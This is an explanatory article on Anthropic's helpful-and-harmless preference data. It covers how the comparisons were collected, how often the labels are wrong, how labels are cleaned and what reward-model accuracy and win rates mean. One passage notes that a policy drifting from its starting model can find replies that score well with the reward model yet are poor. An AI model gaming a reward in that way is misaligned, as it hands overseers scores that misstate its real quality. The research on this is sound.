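# Training dialogue models on the Anthropic helpful and harmless preference data and judging them by win rate

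## The dialogue data, the learned reward and the win rate

The HH ("helpful and harmless") data are a public set of about 170,000 comparisons between chatbot replies, which the AI company Anthropic began to release in 2022. For each comparison, a person talked with a language model, saw two possible replies to the latest message, and picked one. Researchers use such comparisons to adjust a language model so that people will prefer its replies, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They then tend to report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the adjusted model's reply to another reply to the same message.

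Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how they gathered the data and what they trained on them. They wanted to know whether the training technique worked, and they largely let the paid workers who compared responses decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

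Most of these crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and the rest from the freelancing site Upwork. About 20 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the early data. Bai and colleagues kept working with the people whose dialogues were varied and well written, because they guessed that good writers would also be good judges of replies. They did not select workers by how well they chose between replies.

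A worker typed a message, saw two replies, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two, and picked one. The conversation continued from there, and a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, people asked for advice, information or help with a document, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other task, red teaming, people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave, such as by getting it to use toxic language or help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the data contain no ties and don't show how strong each preference was.

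Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The models improved during the project, and the data fall into three tranches. The base tranche came from a model that behaved roughly as if it had just read some sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For the rejection-sampling tranche, the same kind of model wrote a batch of replies, most often 16. A network trained on the base tranche scored them, and the workers saw the ones that scored well. The online tranche came from models already trained by reinforcement learning on earlier comparisons. Anthropic replaced these models roughly once a week for about five weeks.

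The table shows the paper's rounded counts alongside those of the public release. The public release counts come from *CLHA* (2024), a paper on a different training method.

| Subset | Paper | Released training pairs | Released test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, base | 44,000 | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Harmless, base | 42,000 | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Helpful, rejection sampling | 52,000 | 52,421 | 2,749 |
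| Harmless, rejection sampling | 2,000 | none listed | none listed |
| Helpful, online | 22,000 | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Total | 162,000 | 160,800 | 8,552 |

The release has 169,352 pairs, more than the paper's total, probably because the paper counts only training pairs. Its figures match the release's training counts in every subset that appears in both. Test pairs make up about 5 percent of the release. The 2,000 rejection-sampled red-teaming comparisons have no subset of their own. They could be in the harmless base subset, which has 44,849 training and test pairs combined, but the paper's figures for the helpful subsets don't match their combined totals, so this explanation is weaker.

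Each conversation has about four comparisons, so the "170k dialogues" that later papers often cite are probably closer to 40,000 separate conversations. Many records share most of their text with another record.

Helpfulness comparisons make up about 73 percent of the release, and their typical subjects are everyday ones such as cooking, history and holidays. Typical subjects in the harmless part include digital piracy, alcohol and relationships. A score averaged over the whole test set therefore mostly measures performance on everyday requests.

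### What one record contains

Each line of the released files is a record with two text fields, named "chosen" and "rejected". Both fields hold the whole conversation up to that point, with a label in front of each speaker's turn, followed by one final reply. The two fields differ only in that last reply. Such a record is a *preference pair*, and the text that both fields share is the *prompt*. Here is an invented pair with a prompt of a single message:

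| Field | Prompt | Final reply |
|---|---|---|
| chosen | How do I keep a pot of basil alive in my kitchen? | Put it in your sunniest window and water it when the top of the soil feels dry. Pinch off the tips now and then so that it grows bushier. |
| rejected | (the same text) | Basil is a herb that many people use in Italian cooking. Do you like Italian food? |

In the helpful subsets, the chosen reply is the one the worker picked. In the harmless subset, workers picked the worse reply, so the chosen reply is the one they did *not* pick. "Chosen" therefore marks the reply that training should favour in every subset, but a chosen reply in the harmless subset can still be harmful. If both replies to a would-be burglar contain burglary tips, the chosen reply is the one with the less useful tips.

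*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the Anthropic preference data and classified about 4,200 chosen replies from the harmless part by hand. Only 11.8 percent declined for safety reasons or usefully explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5 percent were harmless because the model had failed in some way, such as by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful. The exact shares are uncertain because the auditors did the classifying themselves and read each conversation once, but the first group would have to be much larger for "harmless" to be a fair description of the typical chosen reply.

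The red-teaming task also affected the prompts. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker picked, so later prompts in this subset contain the more harmful reply from each earlier turn. Bai and colleagues later considered this a mistake for training, because past the first turn their models had no examples of sophisticated answers to harmful requests, such as explaining the harm and trying to talk the person out of it. They recommended that others have workers pick the better reply instead.

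*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dataset card, the description published with the files, presents the data as material for training preference or reward models and cautions that some of the content may offend or upset. The card also warns against using the data for supervised fine-tuning of dialogue agents, which means training a chatbot to imitate the replies. The audit suggests one good reason for that warning: a model that imitates the chosen replies in the harmless part will mostly imitate failures and harmful answers. Even so, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on the chosen replies in *Direct Preference Optimization* because no ready-made starting model existed for the task, and others have done the same.

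### From preference pairs to a win rate

The usual procedure begins with a *reward model*, a neural network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, the reward. Bai and colleagues call it a preference model. Training raises the rewards of chosen replies relative to those of rejected ones, on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the difference between two rewards determines the probability of preferring one reply to the other. The standard check is *reward accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher reward, which would be 50 percent for random guessing.

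The *policy* is the language model that writes the replies, and the one the researchers want to improve. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over replies $y$ to a prompt $x$, and it begins as a copy of a *starting policy*, $\pi_0$. With PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. DPO, a popular alternative, fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

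Both methods limit how far the policy may drift. A reward model has learned from one particular body of text, and a policy that wanders far from it can hit on replies that score well and are no good. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To compute the divergence, we sample replies from the trained policy, take the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its original one, and average the results. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, which the starting policy gives equally often, and the trained policy gives the first one 90 percent of the time. The divergence is then $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. PPO training typically subtracts a multiple of the divergence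 from the reward, so moving away from the starting policy helps only if the extra reward exceeds the added penalty.

After training, the researchers take prompts from the test split and sample a reply to each from the policy. A *judge* then sees the prompt, the policy's reply and a comparison reply, and picks the better one. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers, who chatted with two models at once and picked between their replies at every turn. Rafailov and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 and tested only prompts with a single exchange. They compared the policy's reply with the *held-out response*, which is the chosen reply already in the test split. Using GPT-4 costs far less because it needs no new human labels.

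The *win rate* is the judge's average verdict:

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[J(x, y, y')\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of test prompts and $q$ is the source of the comparison reply $y'$. The verdict $J$ is 1 if the judge prefers the policy's reply, 0 if it prefers $y'$, and ½ for a tie. With 100 wins, 20 ties and 80 losses on 200 prompts, the estimated win rate is (100 + 10) / 200, or 55 percent. When $y'$ is the held-out chosen reply, each prompt has only one, so $q$ involves no sampling.

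A win rate depends on the prompts, the opponent and the judge, and it can change a lot when any of them changes. It also doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. A policy that is very slightly better than its opponent on every prompt scores 100 percent, while one that is much better on half the prompts and very slightly worse on the other half scores 50 percent.

### A testbed for training methods

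Anthropic collected the data to make assistants more helpful and less harmful, but most researchers who use it want to test an algorithm. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing Bai and colleagues. Fewer than half were about safety, and most either used the data as a benchmark for optimising on human preferences or cited the work as background.

In 2026 that is still the main use, generally with small and medium models. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) is a typical case. Afzali and colleagues trained a model of at most half a billion parameters on 30 percent of the human labels, had it label the remaining pairs, and trained larger policies on its labels, giving more weight to the confident ones. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat its starting policy 75.2 percent of the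 time on the HH data, against 72.7 percent for one trained on all the human labels. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy from another model family won 69.9 percent of the time with this method and 71.9 percent with all the human labels. Other methods being tested this year aim to save memory during training, as in *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026), or to cope with wrong labels, as in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026).

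The Anthropic helpful and harmless preference data are free and familiar, and a small laboratory can train on them. But the resulting win rate is not a reliable measure of how helpful a policy is.

One reason to doubt a high win rate is that the held-out replies date from 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate chosen replies won 46.2 percent of comparisons with the held-out chosen replies, and the paper's new method raised this to 59.0 percent. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on 200 HH prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the model won 86.5 percent of comparisons according to one judge and 91.5 percent according to another. Their best method reached 96 to 98 percent, although its preference training used a different data set. A recent model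 can therefore beat the 2022 replies nearly every time without learning anything from the HH comparisons, so a high win rate may largely reflect the model the researchers started with.

Papers also differ in the opponent they use. Afzali and colleagues compare each policy with its own starting policy and use a separate reward model as the judge. They point out that a larger model may have a lower win rate simply because its starting policy was better. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) likewise uses each model family's original instruction-following version as the usual opponent. Comparing a 75 percent win rate in one of these papers with a 59 percent win rate in another therefore doesn't show which policy a person would rather talk to.

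Anthropic's crowdworkers judged helpfulness in one task and harmfulness in the other. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) prompts the judge to choose the reply that is "more helpful and harmless", and several other papers use similar wording. No crowdworker made that combined judgment. When one reply is a safe refusal and the other is a useful but risky answer, the judge has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness itself, and the human labels give no direct way to check whether it did so correctly.

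## Checking the preference labels before training

A reward model learns from every label it gets, including the wrong ones. Each HH label records one person's choice in the middle of a conversation. Some of these choices are clear mistakes, and many more are close calls that another worker could have decided differently.

### How often people agreed

Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers for their writing rather than their labelling, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, carefully checked set. They later compared labels on about 320 test pairs and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time, where chance agreement would be 50 percent. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites higher agreement for other preference data, with 76 percent for summaries and 73 percent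 for general instructions.

The 63 percent figure comes from 320 pairs, so its margin of error is about five points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was poor, because their reward models did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

To turn agreement into an error rate, suppose that every pair has one right answer, that researchers find it with probability $r$ and crowdworkers with probability $c$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

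$$A = rc + (1-r)(1-c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2A - 1 = (2r-1)(2c-1)$$

With $A = 0.63$, the right-hand side must equal 0.26. If the researchers never erred, the crowdworkers were right 63 percent of the time. If both groups were equally accurate, each was right about 75 percent of the time. So if the researchers were at least as accurate as the crowdworkers, between a quarter and just over a third of the labels would be wrong. The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that every pair has a right answer.

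Bai and colleagues also found that their largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' labels, matched the researchers' judgments slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This suggests that some of the disagreement between crowdworkers and researchers was random. Random errors tend to cancel out in training, but a model would learn a preference that the crowdworkers shared.

Workers can also miss the same errors. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A second reader who doesn't open the links will make the same choice, so high agreement doesn't rule out this problem.

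### Slips, near-ties and differences in taste

A label can be doubtful for three quite different reasons, and each needs its own treatment.

The worker who labeled a pair may have chosen the wrong reply by mistake. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen reply is "That's a tough one," while the rejected reply is a paragraph of sensible advice.

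The two replies may be about equally good or equally bad. In another of their examples, a person wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both replies only ask what kind of running or program they have in mind. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which should have removed some such pairs, but many remain. Shen and colleagues measured how similar the two replies in each pair were and found many more close matches in the HH data than in UltraFeedback, a preference data set with AI-written labels.

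People may also disagree about which reply is better because they want different things. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes a request for travel recommendations where one reply suggests shopping and the other a zoo. A labeler could prefer either reply without making a mistake.

### How a program decides that a label looks wrong

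Nobody can reread 160,000 pairs by hand, so researchers use models to find the suspicious ones.

Yeh and colleagues formed a committee of eight reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. They chose these over models trained on the HH data, which could have absorbed its errors. Each committee member scored both replies, and its vote counted for the human label if the reply the human chose scored higher. The table gives the results from the first version of the paper, published in October 2024. Yeh and colleagues later rewrote it as a position paper.

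| Votes for the human label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| 8 of 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the committee voted against the human label in about 26 percent of pairs (the top two rows combined). The figure is 21 percent for helpful pairs and 39 percent for harmless ones.

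Wang and colleagues instead trained ten reward models on the HH data itself, shuffling the training order each time. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score and averaged the ten differences. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. As a check, they sorted the validation pairs by this average and had GPT-4 relabel them in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16 percent of the pairs in the lowest group, 54 percent of those near zero and 96 percent of those in the highest group.

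The largest and most recent estimate is from May 2026, when Pan, Yang and colleagues reported in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that Cleanlab had flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH samples, or 39 percent. Cleanlab is an open-source tool that flags labels to which a classifier assigns low probability.

### Why disagreement with a model is not proof of an error

The 39 percent is the easiest of these figures to misread, because an HH label only means that a worker preferred one reply to another. Cleanlab apparently judged each reply alone, with chosen replies labelled good and rejected ones bad, since the sample count of 321,600 is exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in the public release, and Pan and colleagues work with scores for single replies. If the two replies in a pair are nearly identical, a classifier will give them nearly the same score, and one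 of them will look mislabelled whichever one the worker picked. A classifier that had learned nothing would contradict about half the labels.

The other data sets in the same analysis fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged between 1 and 6 percent of samples in the three sets that Pan and colleagues describe as rating each reply directly. It flagged 48 percent in SHP, which, like the HH data, consists of comparisons. The 39 percent probably reflects how poorly comparisons work as labels for single replies more than how often Anthropic's workers were wrong.

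The committee of eight reward models did compare the two replies directly, but their judgments aren't independent. Reward models often learn from the same few data sets, so they can all score direct answers above clarifying questions, for example. They also score general quality, while the harmless labels record which of two replies was less harmful, so a reward model that gives credit for usefulness will sometimes contradict a correct harmlessness label.

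Models trained on the HH data can miss mistakes that most workers made. If most workers preferred responses with dead links because they trusted the links, all ten of Wang and colleagues' models could learn the same preference, and then they would not flag those labels.

Even a perfect predictor of what most people prefer would disagree with many honest labels. If 70 percent of people prefer one reply, 30 percent of workers will pick the other without making a mistake.

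### What readers found in the flagged pairs

Yeh and colleagues took 40 pairs from each of the four rows in the table, half helpful and half harmless, and had three people label every pair. These labelers explained their choices and could answer "both are good" or "both are bad", options that Anthropic's workers did not have.

The readers agreed more often with human labels that had more committee votes, so the votes do carry information. Agreement among the three readers was only fair to moderate, as measured by Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In the harmless part, they often agreed that both replies were bad, and workers who had to pick one anyway may have chosen more or less at random. This fits the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, who found that a large share of the chosen replies were harmful.

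The researchers then sorted the unreliable labels into six types. Each column of this table covers one kind of problem pair, and its percentages add up to 100.

| Type of unreliability | No committee votes, and readers opposed the label | Readers called both replies bad | Readers disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
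| Different criteria, such as answering versus asking | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for "good enough" | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both replies harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both replies false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Labelling mistakes are common only in the first column, which covers a small part of the data. The percentages in that column are consistent with 21 mistakes among 33 pairs, out of the 40 that the readers saw. If that rate held for all the pairs with no committee votes, clear mistakes from this group would make up about 4 percent of the HH data. There are certainly more in the other groups, and a sample of 40 is very small. Still, 4 percent is far below 26 percent, and much of the difference is probably due to near-ties and taste.

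### Flipping and dropping labels

Swapping the chosen and rejected replies corrects a mislabeled pair. If a fraction $e$ of the labels in a group are wrong, swapping every pair leaves a fraction $1-e$ wrong, so it helps only when more than half the labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues' lowest group easily meets this condition if GPT-4's judgments of it are correct. Their group near zero does not, so dropping those pairs or giving them less weight makes more sense.

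Wang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest average differences did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the bottom two tenths made them useful for training.

They then trained policies with PPO on four modified versions of the reward model, which combined flipping the lowest tenth, softening the labels and asking for larger score differences on clearer pairs. GPT-4 compared each policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model. The changes helped far more on harmless prompts, where the labels were worse. Three of the four versions won between 59 and 69 percent of those comparisons and lost at most 10 percent. On helpful prompts, no version won more than 28 percent, and over half the comparisons were ties.

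Yeh and colleagues based their cleaning rule on what their readers had found:

- They flipped every label that got no committee votes, since many of these were mistakes.
- They removed harmless pairs with one to three votes, where both replies were often bad.
- They kept everything else, including the pairs that seemed to turn on taste.

Based on the shares in their table, this flips about 7 percent of the data and removes about 8 percent. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and on the original, then used GPT-4o to compare the two models' responses to 100 test prompts. The model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 percent of the time, the best result among the 11 cleaning methods they tried. With three other training methods, the win-or-tie rate was between 71 and 73 percent.

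These win-or-tie rates overstate the improvement because they count ties as full wins. If 30 of the 77 percentage points had been ties, the ordinary win rate, which counts a tie as half a win, would have been 62 percent. The test was also small, and GPT-4o may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward models used for the cleaning. The result is decent evidence that cleaning helped, but not that it helped by 27 points.

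Yeh and colleagues report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72 to 83 percent after cleaning, but they tested each model on its own version of the test set. Cleaning removes or reverses the labels that reward models predict least accurately, so accuracy would probably rise even if the model had learned nothing new.

### Softer labels and noise-aware losses

For a near-tie, there is no correct label to restore. Ordinary training on the Bradley–Terry assumption minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. This loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so training pushes two equally good replies further and further apart. *Label smoothing* replaces it with

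$$-(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the best score difference is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is zero, which is right for a true tie.

A *noise-aware loss* accounts for the probability $\varepsilon$ that a label was flipped. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares several such losses by how strongly they push the model towards each pair's recorded label. The last two columns of the table below give worked examples with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

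| Loss | Strength of the push | Model finds the label likely ($p = 0.9$) | Model finds the label unlikely ($p = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1-p$ | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | $1-p-\varepsilon$ | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| rDPO | $1-p+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| FA-DPO | $\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)p}{(1-2\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon}(1-p)$ | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Ordinary DPO makes the largest updates on the pairs whose labels look most wrong. cDPO, which applies label smoothing to DPO, reverses the update once the model becomes too confident. rDPO adds the same amount to every pair's weight in the update, which corrects for random flips on average but doesn't single out the bad labels. FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues' method, estimates a separate $\varepsilon$ for each pair from features such as reply length. It largely ignores a label that looks wrong, and can reverse the update if $\varepsilon$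 exceeds one half.

The researchers tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, where it did very well, but not on the original HH data. HH_Golden is a variant in which the chosen replies are so much better that a model trained with ordinary DPO picks them out 99 percent of the time. The researchers flipped some labels themselves, and a flipped label is much easier to spot when the right answer is that obvious. The HH_Golden result is therefore weak evidence of how well FA-DPO would work on the original data.

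*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* has a more relevant test. Its authors flipped 20, 30 or 40 percent of the original HH training labels at random and trained Llama-2-7B with each loss. GPT-5.1 compared the replies with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the same corrupted data, using 800 prompts and both reply orders. These are the win rates, with a tie counted as half a win:

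| Loss | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 39.6% | 39.6% | 45.4% |
| IPO | 33.2% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| rDPO | 62.6% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| Dr.DPO | 70.1% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Learned weights | 72.4% | 80.4% | 62.0% |

IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two replies, and Dr.DPO gives less weight to labels that are improbable under the model. The last row is the paper's own method, which trains a small network to weight each pair based on whether the model's preference stays the same after the prompt is translated from English to Chinese and back.

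Two of the five losses did worse than ordinary DPO, so a loss designed for noisy labels isn't automatically a safe choice. All of them used the same learning rate and one pass through the data, which may have suited some better than others.

The advantage also shrank when 40 percent of the labels were flipped. At that level, the small network gave nearly the same average weight to the untouched labels (0.52) as to the flipped ones (0.50). The experiment treats the original labels as correct, so the true error rate was probably higher than stated. If 25 percent were already wrong, flipping 40 percent at random would leave 45 percent wrong, close to the 50 percent expected from random labels. Every condition included added flips, so the comparison doesn't show which loss works best on the HH data as released.

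None of these remedies suits labels that reflect a real difference in taste, because flipping or dropping them removes a legitimate preference and a noise-aware loss treats that preference as an error. It is better to collect labels from several people for each pair and keep them all. If seven out of ten people prefer one reply, the training target can be 0.7 instead of 1. None of these experiments used this approach, which would require paying for new labels because the public HH files have only one per pair.

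### A short check to run first

A team that plans to train on the HH data can learn a good deal from a few days of work.

1. Remove exact duplicates, and mark pairs whose two replies are nearly the same. Keep all the records from one conversation on the same side of the division between training and test data.
2. Keep the helpful and harmless pairs apart, and report every figure separately for each. A combined figure hides the weaker labels in the harmless part.
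3. Draw about 200 pairs at random from each part and give them to two readers who work separately. Hide the original label, shuffle the order of the replies, allow "both good" and "both bad", and ask for a one-line reason. Have the readers check facts and open links.
4. Report how often the readers agreed with each other, how often each agreed with the original label, and how often they called both replies bad. With 200 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to seven points.

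If the readers agree with each other 85 percent of the time but with the original labels only 63 percent, many labels are probably mistakes worth correcting. If the readers agree with each other only 65 percent of the time, the paired responses are close in quality or the choice between them depends on taste, and flipping labels will mostly replace one person's opinion with another's.

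## Training the reward model and reading its accuracy

Researchers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score. Bai and colleagues put a special marker at the end of each reply and read the score there. They first trained their models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then made one pass through the HH comparisons, because further passes risk overfitting.

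### From a score gap to a loss

Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. In symbols, the Bradley–Terry assumption is:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

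Suppose the model gives the useful reply about the basil plant a score of 2.3 and the other reply 1.3. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the worker prefers the useful reply is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73 percent. If the worker did prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.31$. If the worker picked the other reply, the loss is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.31$, and training would push the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order.

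| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scored reply | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Adding 5 to both basil scores changes nothing in this table. The offset can also differ from prompt to prompt, because the loss never compares replies to different prompts. So a reward of 2.3 for the basil reply and 0.4 for a reply about taxes doesn't show that the first question got the better answer. To compare several reward models on one chart, Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on a few thousand held-out samples. This removes one overall offset per model but not the differences in offset between prompts.

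The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that gaps between scores add up. If reply A scores 2 points higher than B, and B scores 2 points higher than C, then A scores 4 points higher than C and should be preferred to it 98 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that the real gap would be smaller.

### Accuracy figures from 2022 to 2026

Reward accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, regardless of the size of the gap. The final reward model in the original work, trained on all the data, reached 74 percent on the base test set, 70 percent on the rejection-sampling set and 67 percent on the online set. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first turn of a conversation and nearly constant after that.

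The replies improved from one tranche to the next, and better replies are harder to rank. Bai and colleagues checked this by keeping only the pairs where both replies scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold, and they gave three reasons. Telling two sophisticated replies apart may take more skill, the training data contain few excellent replies, and two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores, so many of these pairs have little difference to detect. The last reason would apply even to a perfect reward model, so 67 percent accuracy on the online set isn't necessarily a worse result than 74 percent on the base set.

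For helpfulness data alone, they fitted a formula to the accuracy of models with $P$ parameters trained on $D$ comparisons:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^4}$$

If the logarithms are natural, using ten times the parameters adds 1.6 points of accuracy and using ten times the data adds 3.5. Accuracy thus rises slowly with scale, and the latest results are no higher. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small models on the helpful part, the harmless part or both. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained larger models on each part separately. In the table, each model's test pairs come from the same part as its training pairs.

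| Reward model | Paper | Helpful | Harmless | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Tanwar and Atanasova | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Tanwar and Atanasova | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Le and colleagues | 69.5% | 70.0% | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Le and colleagues | 72.6% | 72.5% | not given |
| Qwen3-8B | Le and colleagues | 71.3% | 72.7% | not given |

The SmolLM2 model's higher score is only weak evidence that it is better than the 8-billion-parameter models, even though it has less than a quarter of their parameters. Tanwar and Atanasova chose the best checkpoint of each run using the same pairs on which they report results, which slightly inflates their figures. Le and colleagues used about 2,300 test pairs, so each of their percentages also has a margin of error of nearly two points.

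The test pairs behind "accuracy on HH" also differ between papers. Le and colleagues used 2,332 helpful test pairs, close to the 2,354 in the base test set, although they trained on about 115,000 helpful pairs, which requires all three tranches. If their test pairs did come from the base tranche, they measured helpful accuracy on the easiest part of the data. Afzali and colleagues dropped every sample longer than 512 tokens, which left 1,878 helpful and 1,927 harmless test pairs.

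Some reported accuracy figures come from training data rather than a test set. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model with 435 million parameters and found that it matched 74 percent of the labels on the 160,800 HH training pairs, up from 57 percent for an earlier version that had not trained on them. The model had not memorised the quarter of the labels it failed to match, and memory may have helped it little on the rest.

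Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy often correlates poorly with the performance of the policy trained on the reward.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Reward models of very different sizes and dates all reach an accuracy in the low seventies, in percent. Mistakes in the labels are a likely reason, since a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong.

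The earlier formula for agreement between researchers and crowdworkers also works for a model and a set of labels, again assuming that every pair has one truly better reply. If a share $e$ of the labels is flipped at random and the model identifies the better reply in a share $a$ of pairs, its measured accuracy is

$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

With $e = 0.25$, a model that is right 90 percent of the time has a measured accuracy of $0.675 + 0.025$, or 70 percent, and a perfect model has a measured accuracy of 75 percent. Measured differences in accuracy between models are therefore half the true differences.

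Solving the formula for true accuracy gives $a = (A-e)/(1-2e)$. The Llama-3.1-8B model's 72.6 percent on helpful pairs would mean a true accuracy of 78 percent if a tenth of the labels were wrong, 88 percent if a fifth were wrong, and 95 percent if a quarter were. Estimates of label noise in this data are far too imprecise to choose between these. Under the same assumptions, no model can score above $1-e$, so the SmolLM2 model's 74.5 percent would rule out a flip rate much above a quarter on its test pairs.

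True ties affect the arithmetic in the same way. If half the pairs were ties with random labels and the other half had correct labels, the best possible score would again be 75 percent. In that case, though, a model that scored 75 percent would have nothing left to learn, and relabelling the pairs would not raise the best possible score.

Random flips describe the HH labels poorly, though, because a reward model also learns the mistakes that workers share and then matches those wrong labels in the test set. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of pairs and a quarter of the labels are wrong. If the wrong labels were random flips, its measured accuracy would be 65 percent. If instead the labels were wrong on 20 percent of the pairs the model gets right and 45 percent of the pairs it gets wrong, a quarter would still be wrong overall, but its measured accuracy would be $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2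 \times 0.45$, or 73 percent. A model that reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100 percent.

Label errors also cluster in the close pairs. In Yeh and colleagues' committee, all eight reward models favoured the same reply in 49 percent of helpful pairs, and the human label matched their choice in 86 percent of those cases. If a quarter of all labels were flipped at random, the match could not exceed 75 percent, however good the committee was. So the clear pairs have better labels than the average pair, and the unclear ones must have worse. In the harmless part, the match was only 74 percent.

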